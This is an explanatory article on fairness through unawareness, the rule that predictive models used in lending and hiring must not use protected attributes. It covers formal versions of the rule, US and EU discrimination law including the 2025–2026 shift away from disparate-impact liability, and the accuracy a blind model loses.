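# Forbidding models to use protected attributes: what the rule demands and what it costs in accuracy

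## The rule, its versions and the terms needed to follow it

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a predictive model that helps make decisions about people must not use protected attributes. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts decisions. For example, a lender follows the rule when it deletes the "sex" column from its records before building a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Hiring, insurance and medicine have their own versions of the practice. Many machine learning researchers consider the rule too weak to guarantee fairness, and some argue that it can harm the people it is meant to protect. It has lasted despite these criticisms, partly for legal and technical reasons.

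### What the lender's model does

The lender's records hold one row for each past borrower. The columns that describe the borrower at the time of application, such as income, occupation and existing debt, are the features. The column that shows what happened afterwards, repayment or default, is the label. In training, a program searches for a formula, called the model, that turns the features of past borrowers into good guesses at their labels. In prediction, the lender applies the model to a new applicant, whose label nobody yet knows, and usually gets back a probability, such as a 65% chance of repayment.

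To turn a predicted probability into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, the probability at which the decision changes. The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, because four repaid loans then cover one default. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a diabetes test in their 2023 rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, they reason, doctors should screen anyone whose risk is at least 2%.

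Accuracy is the share of people for whom the yes-or-no prediction matches the label. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a threshold of 50% maximises it (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*). A lender that fears defaults more than missed customers will accept lower accuracy in return for higher profit.

### The formal rule

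Write x for the permitted features, a for the protected attribute and f for the model. The rule is then

f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x, a and a′.

Two applicants who match on every permitted feature must get the same output, whatever their sex. A model that meets this condition is called blind, and one that takes the protected attribute as an input is called aware. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) states the condition for a lender and two groups as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1), where x is the applicant's permitted features and 0 and 1 are the groups.

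The function f has to cover the whole path from application to decision. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) therefore bars the attribute from both the score and the choice of threshold. A lender breaks the rule if it computes the score without using sex but sets the approval threshold at 75% for women and 80% for men.

The equation restricts the function but not its results. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that the model uses only one feature, whether an applicant's income is high or low.

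| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High-income applicants | 700 | 500 |
| Share of them who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Low-income applicants | 300 | 500 |
| Share of them who would repay | 60% | 68% |

A blind model fitted to these people predicts 90% for everyone with a high income and 65% for everyone with a low one. With a threshold of 80%, the lender approves the high-income applicants and turns down the rest. (Its decisions match the eventual outcome for 68% of applicants. Approving everybody would raise accuracy to 80% and earn nothing, since 400 defaults at four times the cost would cancel 1,600 repayments.)

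Most other fairness rules in machine learning concern results, and this blind model breaks the three best-known ones. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, would require the lender to approve the same share of each group. It approves 70% of men and 50% of women, a selection-rate gap of 20 percentage points. Equal error rates would require the lender to make mistakes equally often in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a strict form of this rule, which compares the groups both among people who would repay and among people who would default, and a looser form, which compares them only among people who would repay. The lender breaks both forms, because it approves 78% of the men who would repay and 57% of the women who would. Calibration would require that, in each group, people given the same predicted chance of repaying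 actually repay at that rate. Among applicants given a 65% chance, 60% of the men and 68% of the women repay. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, risk estimates that ignore group membership are usually miscalibrated.

Satisfying a rule about results can require breaking the rule about inputs. The lender could approve 60% of each group by turning down 100 high-income men and accepting 100 low-income women, but it would have to look at sex. With these records, the lender can equalize approval rates without using sex only if it ignores income too.

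### Four versions

People who defend or attack the rule often have different versions of it in mind. All four versions below produce a blind model, but they differ in how much information the lender has to give up.

The weakest version lets the lender use the attribute in training but not in prediction. The lender keeps the sex column in its file of past borrowers, and the training program uses it, for example to penalise any formula that would approve men more often than women. The finished model takes only income, occupation and debt as inputs. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. The earliest used the attribute to remove rules from an expert system, and later ones use it to alter the training data or constrain the search for a formula. Their designers assume that these methods are acceptable where using the attribute as an input would be disparate treatment,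 the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute (the nearest EU term is direct discrimination). Lipton and colleagues dispute this assumption because a model can satisfy the equation and still violate the legal ban. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) raises the more practical objection that using the attribute only in the training constraint can give worse results than using it openly, for much the same reasons that leaving it out altogether can.

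*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, states a stricter version of the rule, which removes the attribute from training as well. The lender deletes the column before training begins, so the program cannot detect or correct a gap between men and women. The lender may still keep the column in a separate file and compare approval rates afterwards. The model still uses first names and occupations.

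Removing proxies goes further. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute. The lender would delete first names and titles such as "Mrs", and would then have to decide about career breaks, part-time work and occupation. The lender would find it hard to know where to stop. In the invented example even income is a proxy, since 58% of the high-income applicants are men, and a lender can hardly do without it. *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide for practitioners, calls identifying every possible proxy "practically impossible".

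The last version forbids the lender even to ask about the applicant's sex. Michael Rovatsos, in a lecture for the University of Edinburgh, describes ignoring the attribute in training and "maybe not even collecting it". If the application form has no question about sex, nobody can feed the answer to the model, even by accident. But the lender then cannot measure its own selection-rate gap or test which features are proxies, because both require a sample of applicants whose sex it knows. Not collecting the attribute therefore makes its proxies harder to remove, and a lender that never asks about sex may well leave all of them in place.

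### The names and where they came from

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used the phrase "fairness through blindness" for ignoring group membership. They argued instead that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. This requires an explicit measure of how similar two people are for the task, which is the "awareness" in the title.

The phrase "fairness through unawareness" echoes the title *Fairness Through Awareness*. Hardt and colleagues used it in 2016 for a naive approach that they dismissed in a sentence. The definition that later authors quote comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which counts an algorithm as fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes to reach a decision. *Counterfactual Fairness* cites *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016)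 as a more general form of the approach. That earlier paper does not use the phrase. It argues that fairness depends partly on which inputs people consider fair to use, and that researchers had looked only at outcomes.

The term "blinding," as applied to models, also has a precedent in hiring. Employers hide applicants' race from the people who judge them, and *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) describes removing race from a machine's inputs as the same strategy.

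"Anti-classification" comes from American constitutional law. *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) contrasts it with antisubordination. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes anticlassification as a colourblind principle concerned with individuals, and antisubordination as a principle concerned with inequalities in the status of groups. In machine learning, the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) used the word for one of three formal definitions of fairness. The definition in its abstract bars decisions from using protected attributes or their proxies. According to The Morning Paper's summary, *The measure and mismeasure of fairness* (2020), the formal condition covers only the protected attributes themselves. The word can therefore refer to a ban on protected attributes alone or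 to one that also covers their proxies.

Lipton and colleagues chose the term "treatment parity" to separate the mathematical definition from the legal one. Computer scientists had been using "disparate treatment" for any model that takes a protected attribute as an input. The legal term is broader, since it also covers intentional discrimination through a proxy, such as a literacy test for voters.

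### Why engineers adopt it

The rule is easy to check, because an auditor can read the list of features and the lender can show a regulator a record of what it left out. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (Varley and Belle, 2019) calls the rule "extremely simple to guarantee", though it uses it only as a baseline to improve on. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, says this check is the easiest to do, but also the hardest to defend.

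If an auditor cannot see the list, or the attribute is on it, software testers can change the attribute in a record and see whether the decision changes. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) builds such a test and shows that even the simple rule is hard to check when other features depend on the attribute. Suppose a file has a column for family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. A model that rejects wives and accepts husbands passes the test if the tester changes only the sex column, because the altered record still contains the word "wife". *Fairness Invariants* therefore changes such logically dependent features along with the attribute, which makes its test stricter than the equation. The test draws on the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, who ask whether the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the effects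 of membership changed too.

Cooper and Bousdira (2026) address the same difficulty differently in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*. They call a decision fair if it has a fair explanation, which is roughly a minimal set of feature values that determines the decision and includes no protected feature. Checking whether a set determines the decision requires accounting for the constraints between features, and they show that ignoring those constraints can change whether a decision counts as fair.

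The rule also spares the engineer from choosing among conflicting measures of fairness. The best-known dispute over such measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Varley and Belle recount, the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates differed between black and white defendants, while its developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were calibrated. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups. Kusner and colleagues remark that a practitioner, lawmaker or judge may find it hard to decide which definition of fairness to use. The blind rule also needs less data. To compare error rates, a lender must know which rejected applicants would have repaid, and it never observes that. Somebody still has to decide which attributes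 to protect and which version of the rule to apply.

Finally, the rule stops a model from learning a direct penalty. If loan officers in the past marked women down, and their judgements supply the labels, a program trained with the sex column can learn to subtract points for being a woman. Without the column, it can't do so directly. Varley and Belle accept this but note that a model can still pick up bias indirectly through other features. How much the protection is worth depends on which way the attribute would have moved the predictions. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* points out that people who defend blinding by its consequences assume that including the attribute would probably hurt groups that are already disadvantaged. That may often be right, but it is wrong in the invented example, where an aware model would raise the prediction for low-income women from 65% to 68%.

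At a threshold of 80%, that correction changes no decision. But if a default cost only twice what a repaid loan earns, the threshold would fall to about 67%, and the blind model would turn away 500 women to whom the lender could have lent at a profit. One question about the rule is therefore when leaving out the attribute lowers accuracy, by how much, and who bears the loss. The other is whether deleting the column still achieves the rule's purpose if proxies such as first names and occupations let a blind model separate men from women almost as well as the column would.

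## What statutes, courts and regulators require

Discrimination law can forbid the use of an accurate prediction. *Los Angeles v. Manhart*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978, concerned the pension plan of the city's water and power department. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department deducted about 15% more from a woman's pay than from a man's. Nobody disputed the life tables, but the Court ruled for the women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man. Those women had taken home less pay than their male colleagues for years without getting a longer pension in return.

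Lawyers often summarise *Manhart* as a duty to judge people as individuals and not by group averages. No predictive model could comply with that duty if it were taken literally. The lender's blind model in the invented example gives every low-income applicant a 65% chance of repayment because that is the average for people with low incomes, and a careful applicant with a low income could make the same complaint as the women in Los Angeles. Stevens wrote that insurance always makes people with low risks subsidise people with high ones, and that only habit makes it seem fairer to pool the fit with the flabby than to pool men with women. The Court ruled as it did because Congress had prohibited the use of a few groupings, including sex. *Manhart* therefore supports a ban on using protected attributes, but it does not create a general right not to be judged by group averages.

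In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had defended the law with records showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18% of women. The men's arrest rate was about eleven times the women's, but 98% of the men had no such arrest, so the statistic was weak evidence about any one man. A government that classifies people by sex must show that doing so is substantially related to an important goal. If it classifies them by race, it must show that it has a compelling interest and no less sweeping way to pursue it. These constitutional tests apply to governments, while private lenders and employers are subject to statutes.

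The individual principle fits the anticlassification view, which Balkin and Siegel contrast with antisubordination. Both sides can cite Justice John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in 1896, when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on railways. Harlan called the Constitution "color-blind" and wrote in the same passage that the country had no caste. People who read him as forbidding classification think it is wrong to sort citizens by race at all, whoever gains from it. Their rule protects everyone in the same way and spares judges from deciding which groups have suffered enough to deserve help. Others read him as forbidding caste, so they object to practices that keep a group down, and a rule against noticing race can leave those practices in place. Justice Sonia Sotomayor took this side in 2023 when she wrote that "ignoring race will not equalize a society that is racially unequal".

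An aware model would raise the invented lender's predictions for low-income women and lower them for low-income men. On the anticlassification view, the lender would then be discriminating against those men, however accurate the new predictions were. Someone who holds the antisubordination view would welcome the correction and expect the lender to justify the blind model instead, because of its 20-point gap in selection rates.

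### Bans on direct use

Credit law comes closest to the engineer's rule. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the list to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer rights. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for since 2011. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not "take a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating" creditworthiness. "Prohibited basis" is the regulation's term for a protected attribute.

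The ban covers both loan officers and scoring models. A separate paragraph bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a loan, including its price. It also bars them from considering an applicant's decision not to state these attributes, so a modeller can't use a blank in the "sex" column as a feature. The wording is less clear about a model that uses the column only in training, because the lender considered sex when building the model even though the model doesn't use an applicant's sex to score them.

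Age is an exception. A lender whose scoring system rests on data and is statistically sound may use age as a predictive variable, provided that it does not count old age against anybody aged 62 or over. If the system awards s points to each age group, the condition is

s(62 and over) ≥ s(g) for every younger group g.

A lender may therefore give a 45-year-old more points than a 25-year-old, but it cannot give a 70-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old for being older, even if 70-year-olds default more often. Loan officers who rely on their own judgement may consider age only where it bears on something else, such as whether an applicant near retirement will keep enough income to repay. The CFPB also lets a lender use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, and does not regard this as scoring age. Under the formal rule, such a system would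 still count as aware of age.

In the 1980s the US Employment Service and its state partners ranked many job seekers on a general aptitude test by their percentile within their own racial group, so the same raw score could earn different rankings. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added a provision to Title VII. Under it, employers may not adjust test scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the lender that approves women at 75% and men at 80% did the same in hiring, it would break this provision as well as the formal rule. The provision has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate. An employer who finds that a test underestimates how well women will do the job may replace the test, but may not add points to women's scores. It is uncertain whether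 a score that a model computes from a résumé counts as an employment test.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by treating race as one factor among many in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that their programmes had no end date, and that admissions are zero-sum, so favouring some applicants disadvantages others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give credit for the courage or determination they describe, but Roberts wrote that it must assess each applicant "as an individual". An admissions model therefore may not use race as an input, but it may use the essay, even though an essay about race reveals the writer's race. The ruling rests on the Equal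 Protection Clause of the Constitution and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. It does not directly govern private lenders, though regulators now cite it against them.

The EU's highest court reached much the same result as *Manhart* for insurance, but for different reasons. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let member states make an exception where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, and insurers had to price new contracts without using sex. The court objected that the directive aimed at equal premiums yet allowed an exception with no time limit. It did not dispute the data or say that averages wrong individuals. Juliane Kokott,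 the Advocate General who advised the court, had argued more broadly that insurers use sex as a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure. The ruling concerns only sex, and EU law has no similar ban on pricing insurance by age.

### Where the law allows direct use

American criminal courts have been more tolerant of direct use of protected attributes. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin had seen his COMPAS risk scores, and Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that objection because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The court wrote that using sex "promotes accuracy", which benefits defendants too, whereas in *Manhart* accuracy was no defence.

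The precedent is weaker than it sounds because Loomis argued that the state had denied him due process. The court noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, which is where the strict rules on classification by sex apply. He also failed to show that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the state said that the tool used it only to compare a defendant with others of the same sex. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the scores' limits.

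Physical tests are another exception. Jay Bauer, a trainee at the FBI, did 29 push-ups when men needed 30 and women needed 14. He sued under Title VII. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different minimums for men and women to account for physical differences, as long as the two standards are equally hard to meet and so impose the same requirement.

American lenders have lost most of an exception that let them use protected attributes. ECOA permits special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, and Regulation B used to let a program require its participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. An April 2026 rule prohibits requirements based on race, colour, national origin or sex in programs that for-profit organisations offer or take part in (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). In August seven federal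 agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to set up such programs, according to the NCUA (2026), which regulates credit unions.

EU data protection law generally forbids firms to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers, the firms that develop AI systems. It let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

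The EU has since amended the AI Act and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the exception now extends to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January to keep the test of strict necessity, as the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers kept it.

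To meet the conditions, a firm must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure and pseudonymise the data it collects, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why it needed them. These conditions fit a blind model whose developer looks at the attribute during testing, but not a model that takes ethnic origin as an input for every new applicant, because the firm would need to keep collecting the data after the correction. The ban on access by others may also make it awkward for a firm to hire an outside auditor.

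### Proxies in court

Regulation B bans a few proxies by name. A lender may not use statistics about which kinds of people are likely to have children, and may not discount income because it comes from part-time work. It may ask whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether the directory lists it under the applicant's name; in the 1970s, the listing was often under the husband's name. The CFPB also requires lenders to judge the reliability of part-time income from the applicant's own circumstances and not from figures for a group, which applies the reasoning of *Manhart* to a feature lenders may use.

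Most features are not on any such list, so a court has to ask why they were chosen. If an employer or lender picks a neutral feature in order to disadvantage a protected group, American courts treat the choice as disparate treatment, just as if the firm had used the protected attribute itself. A strong correlation with the attribute does not prove that purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that put veterans ahead of everyone else for state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court said that a challenger must prove intent by showing that lawmakers acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights would vest. The Court held that length of service is distinct from age, even though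 the two rise together, and that the company would have broken the age discrimination statute only if it had used pension status as a stand-in for age.

This test fits machine learning poorly. A training program gives weight to occupation because occupation predicts repayment, and it has no purposes for a court to examine. Under *Feeney*, a lender that knows that occupation also separates men from women, and keeps it anyway, has acted in spite of the effect rather than because of it. A plaintiff would need evidence about the people involved, such as an email or a change of features just after more women began to apply. *Arlington Heights* (1977) lists circumstances that courts consider, including the history of a decision, the events leading up to it and any departure from normal procedure.

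A claim of disparate impact does not depend on intent. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had openly confined black workers at a North Carolina power station to its labour department. When Title VII took effect, the company began to require a high-school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of black men, and the company had no evidence that either requirement predicted performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the workers because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them.

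Congress wrote the disparate impact theory into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

The invented lender's blind model approves 50% of women and 70% of men, a ratio of 71%. Federal guidelines of 1978 told employers to look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of another's, so by that standard the model would need a justification. The lender has one, since income predicts repayment. A plaintiff might answer that records of rent payments would identify many of the low-income women who repay, and would narrow the gap without raising losses. Following the blind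 rule gives the lender no defence at any stage, and can weaken its case at the last one, because a lender that has never looked at sex will not have looked for alternatives that narrow the gap.

Under European law, direct discrimination does not require intent, and firms can hardly ever justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Courts treat a feature that is inseparable from a protected attribute as the attribute itself. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination.

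Looser proxies can also lead to a finding of direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and under two metres elsewhere, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice told the national court to treat this as direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. The European Commission's guidance after Test-Achats lets insurers use a feature correlated with sex if it affects risk in its own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a large engine even though men drive more powerful cars on average.

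### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since April 2025 the US government has kept the ban on direct use and tried to end liability for disparate impact. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* set a policy of eliminating this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give enforcement low priority. Its central argument is that a business that fears being sued over unequal results will balance its results by race, which civil rights law forbids.

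In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance on proxies to organisations that receive federal money. It describes neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation chooses them because they correlate with a protected attribute, or uses them to favour or disfavour a group. Its examples include recruiting in particular neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up and asking job applicants for "lived experience" or "cultural competence". These are features that help minorities, whereas earlier worries about proxies had mostly concerned features that hurt them. The following month a bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, removed disparate impact from its examination manual. It now looks for lending discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

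The largest change was the CFPB's rewrite of Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026 and effective 90 days later. The old text said that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to credit. The new text says that ECOA does not provide one. Under its official commentary, lenders are liable for neutral practices only where the criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and somebody has designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics".

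Under that wording, the CFPB no longer considers an unintended proxy a violation, however well it predicts the protected attribute. Because the wording mentions advantage as well as disadvantage, it could also apply to a lender that adds rent payments to its model to approve more women. The lender could reply that it added them because they predict repayment. Commenters asked for guidance on what evidence would prove disparate treatment, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) leaves that to the courts.

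The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them hostile. Much of the dispute is about ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits its purpose. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. ECOA has no such phrase and bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected characteristics. The CFPB concludes that Congress meant to ban only disparate treatment. Consumer groups answer that *Griggs* used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that the Supreme Court has never held that a statute must contain language about effects.

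The critics' best precedent is the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. Like ECOA, it bans discrimination without mentioning effects, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Court read it to include disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the section didn't cover disparate impact. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as scoring by age. This difference is real, but the CFPB concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its reading, so a judge could either apply the precedent to ECOA or decline to.

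The legislative history favours the critics. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the key words two years earlier, but this objection is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976. Their other objection, that a committee report is not law, has more force with the present Supreme Court, which puts the text first. Two appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, but with little analysis, and one of the judgments was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed so without deciding.

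Critics told the CFPB that intent is hard to prove when an automated system makes the decision, so a rule that depends on intent will miss much of the discrimination in AI-driven lending. They added that the CFPB had given no example of a lender that balanced its approvals by race, and that credit, unlike a university place, is not zero-sum. The CFPB replied that lenders who fear liability must analyse their policies by protected group and may change them in response to the results, which it regards as a step towards treating individuals differently by race. It also argued that liability burdens AI developers and could keep them from using models that would widen access to credit.

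The CFPB's worry has some basis in case law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the city discarded results that people had already earned, whereas a lender that compares two models before using either takes nothing from any applicant. The Court also left employers free to consider how to design a fair test before giving it.

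Other agencies went further than the CFPB. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on disparate impact under Title VII, advising that the Constitution bars the government from pushing employers into decisions motivated by race. Such opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, announced in August that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, so officials can choose whom to accuse. It also says the agency will keep pursuing intentional discrimination behind neutral policies,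 which judges have long experience of detecting.

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, replied in September. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* points out that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, so disparate impact remains part of federal and state law. They defend it partly as a way to catch well-disguised intentional discrimination and unconscious prejudice. The FTC also wants to catch disguised intent and trusts judges to find it in the evidence about a decision, but the attorneys general doubt that enough such evidence will surface.

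Two lawsuits challenge the new Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies that test lending models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They contend that the CFPB exceeded its powers, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October. They challenge the end of disparate-impact liability, the new limits on special purpose programs and a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the CFPB's interpretation may not survive. In the meantime, lenders who follow the rule in good faith run little risk under ECOA, which protects them even if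 a judge later strikes the rule down.

According to the law firm commentary on Mondaq (2026), lenders should keep analyzing disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for it. A bank's mortgage model and its car-loan model can now be subject to different federal rules, even if they share most of their features.

### Testing without the attribute

Regulation B bars American lenders from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages, so they cannot measure their selection-rate gaps directly. One narrow exception is the self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance, but the CFPB does not allow lenders to use information collected for a self-test when evaluating applicants. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask for the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them. Mortgage lending therefore has the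 most data, and it is also where disparate-impact liability is best established. A car lender facing a claim under state law may have no record of its applicants' race.

Such lenders usually estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, and then updates that share with the applicant's address:

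P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and that an applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in 10,000 of all black Americans and 1 in 10,000 of all white Americans. The odds that the applicant is black are then three to one, a probability of 75%. The lender can add up these probabilities over thousands of applicants to estimate each group's approval rate. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, and individual guesses are often wrong. The FTC calls the method "sordid", a word Roberts had used about sorting people by race, and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The criticism of the estimates is fair, but the errors arise because the lender does not have data on applicants' actual race.

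Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still use such estimates to check their own models, because other laws still hold them responsible for unequal results. The CFPB declined, saying that guidance on complying with ECOA would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other statutes. In the same document, it wrote that liability forces lenders to do fair lending analysis and that this analysis may lead them to discriminate. A cautious lender could conclude that it faces risk whether or not it tests its model.

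European firms have clearer permission, though Article 4a does not require firms outside the high-risk category to look for bias. They also have fewer ways to guess people's protected attributes, because the AI Act forbids using biometric systems to infer race, religion or sexual orientation from features such as the face. To measure a gap between ethnic groups, a firm will often have to ask people their ethnic origin, and applicants may not want to tell a lender or employer.

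## The mathematics of what a model loses without the attribute

A lender that knows its applicants' sex can ignore it, so it can use every rule available to a lender that doesn't know, plus many others. The best rule in the larger set is at least as accurate as the best rule in the smaller one. Withholding sex, or any other input, can therefore never raise the best achievable accuracy. The same is true of the best achievable profit or number of lives saved.

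This proof doesn't show how large the loss is or who bears it. It also compares ideal rules, which only someone who knew the true probabilities could find, and assumes that whoever chooses the rule wants the best one. Real lenders have limited data, and regulators may have good reason to distrust the firms that build the models.

### The size of the loss

Y is the outcome, 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, X is the permitted features, and A is the protected attribute. Let p(x, a) be the true share of applicants with features x in group a who would repay. An aware lender can predict p(x, a) for each applicant, but a blind lender can do no better than q(x), the average of p(x, a) across the groups, weighted by each group's share of applicants with features x.

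One common measure of a prediction is its squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. To compare the two lenders, split the blind lender's error into two parts, Y − q = (Y − p) + (p − q), then square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because the outcomes of applicants with the same features and group average out to p. What remains is the blind lender's extra error:

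E[(Y − q)²] − E[(Y − p)²] = E[(p − q)²] = E[Var(E[Y | X, A] | X)].

Among applicants who share the same permitted features, the true repayment rate may vary between groups. The loss is the variance of that rate, averaged over all applicants. With two groups, the variance is w(1 − w)Δ², where w is group 1's share of the applicants with those features and Δ is the difference between the groups' repayment rates. The loss is zero if applicants with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups. It is also zero if the features reveal everyone's group, because w is then always 0 or 1 and the blind model can infer the attribute from them.

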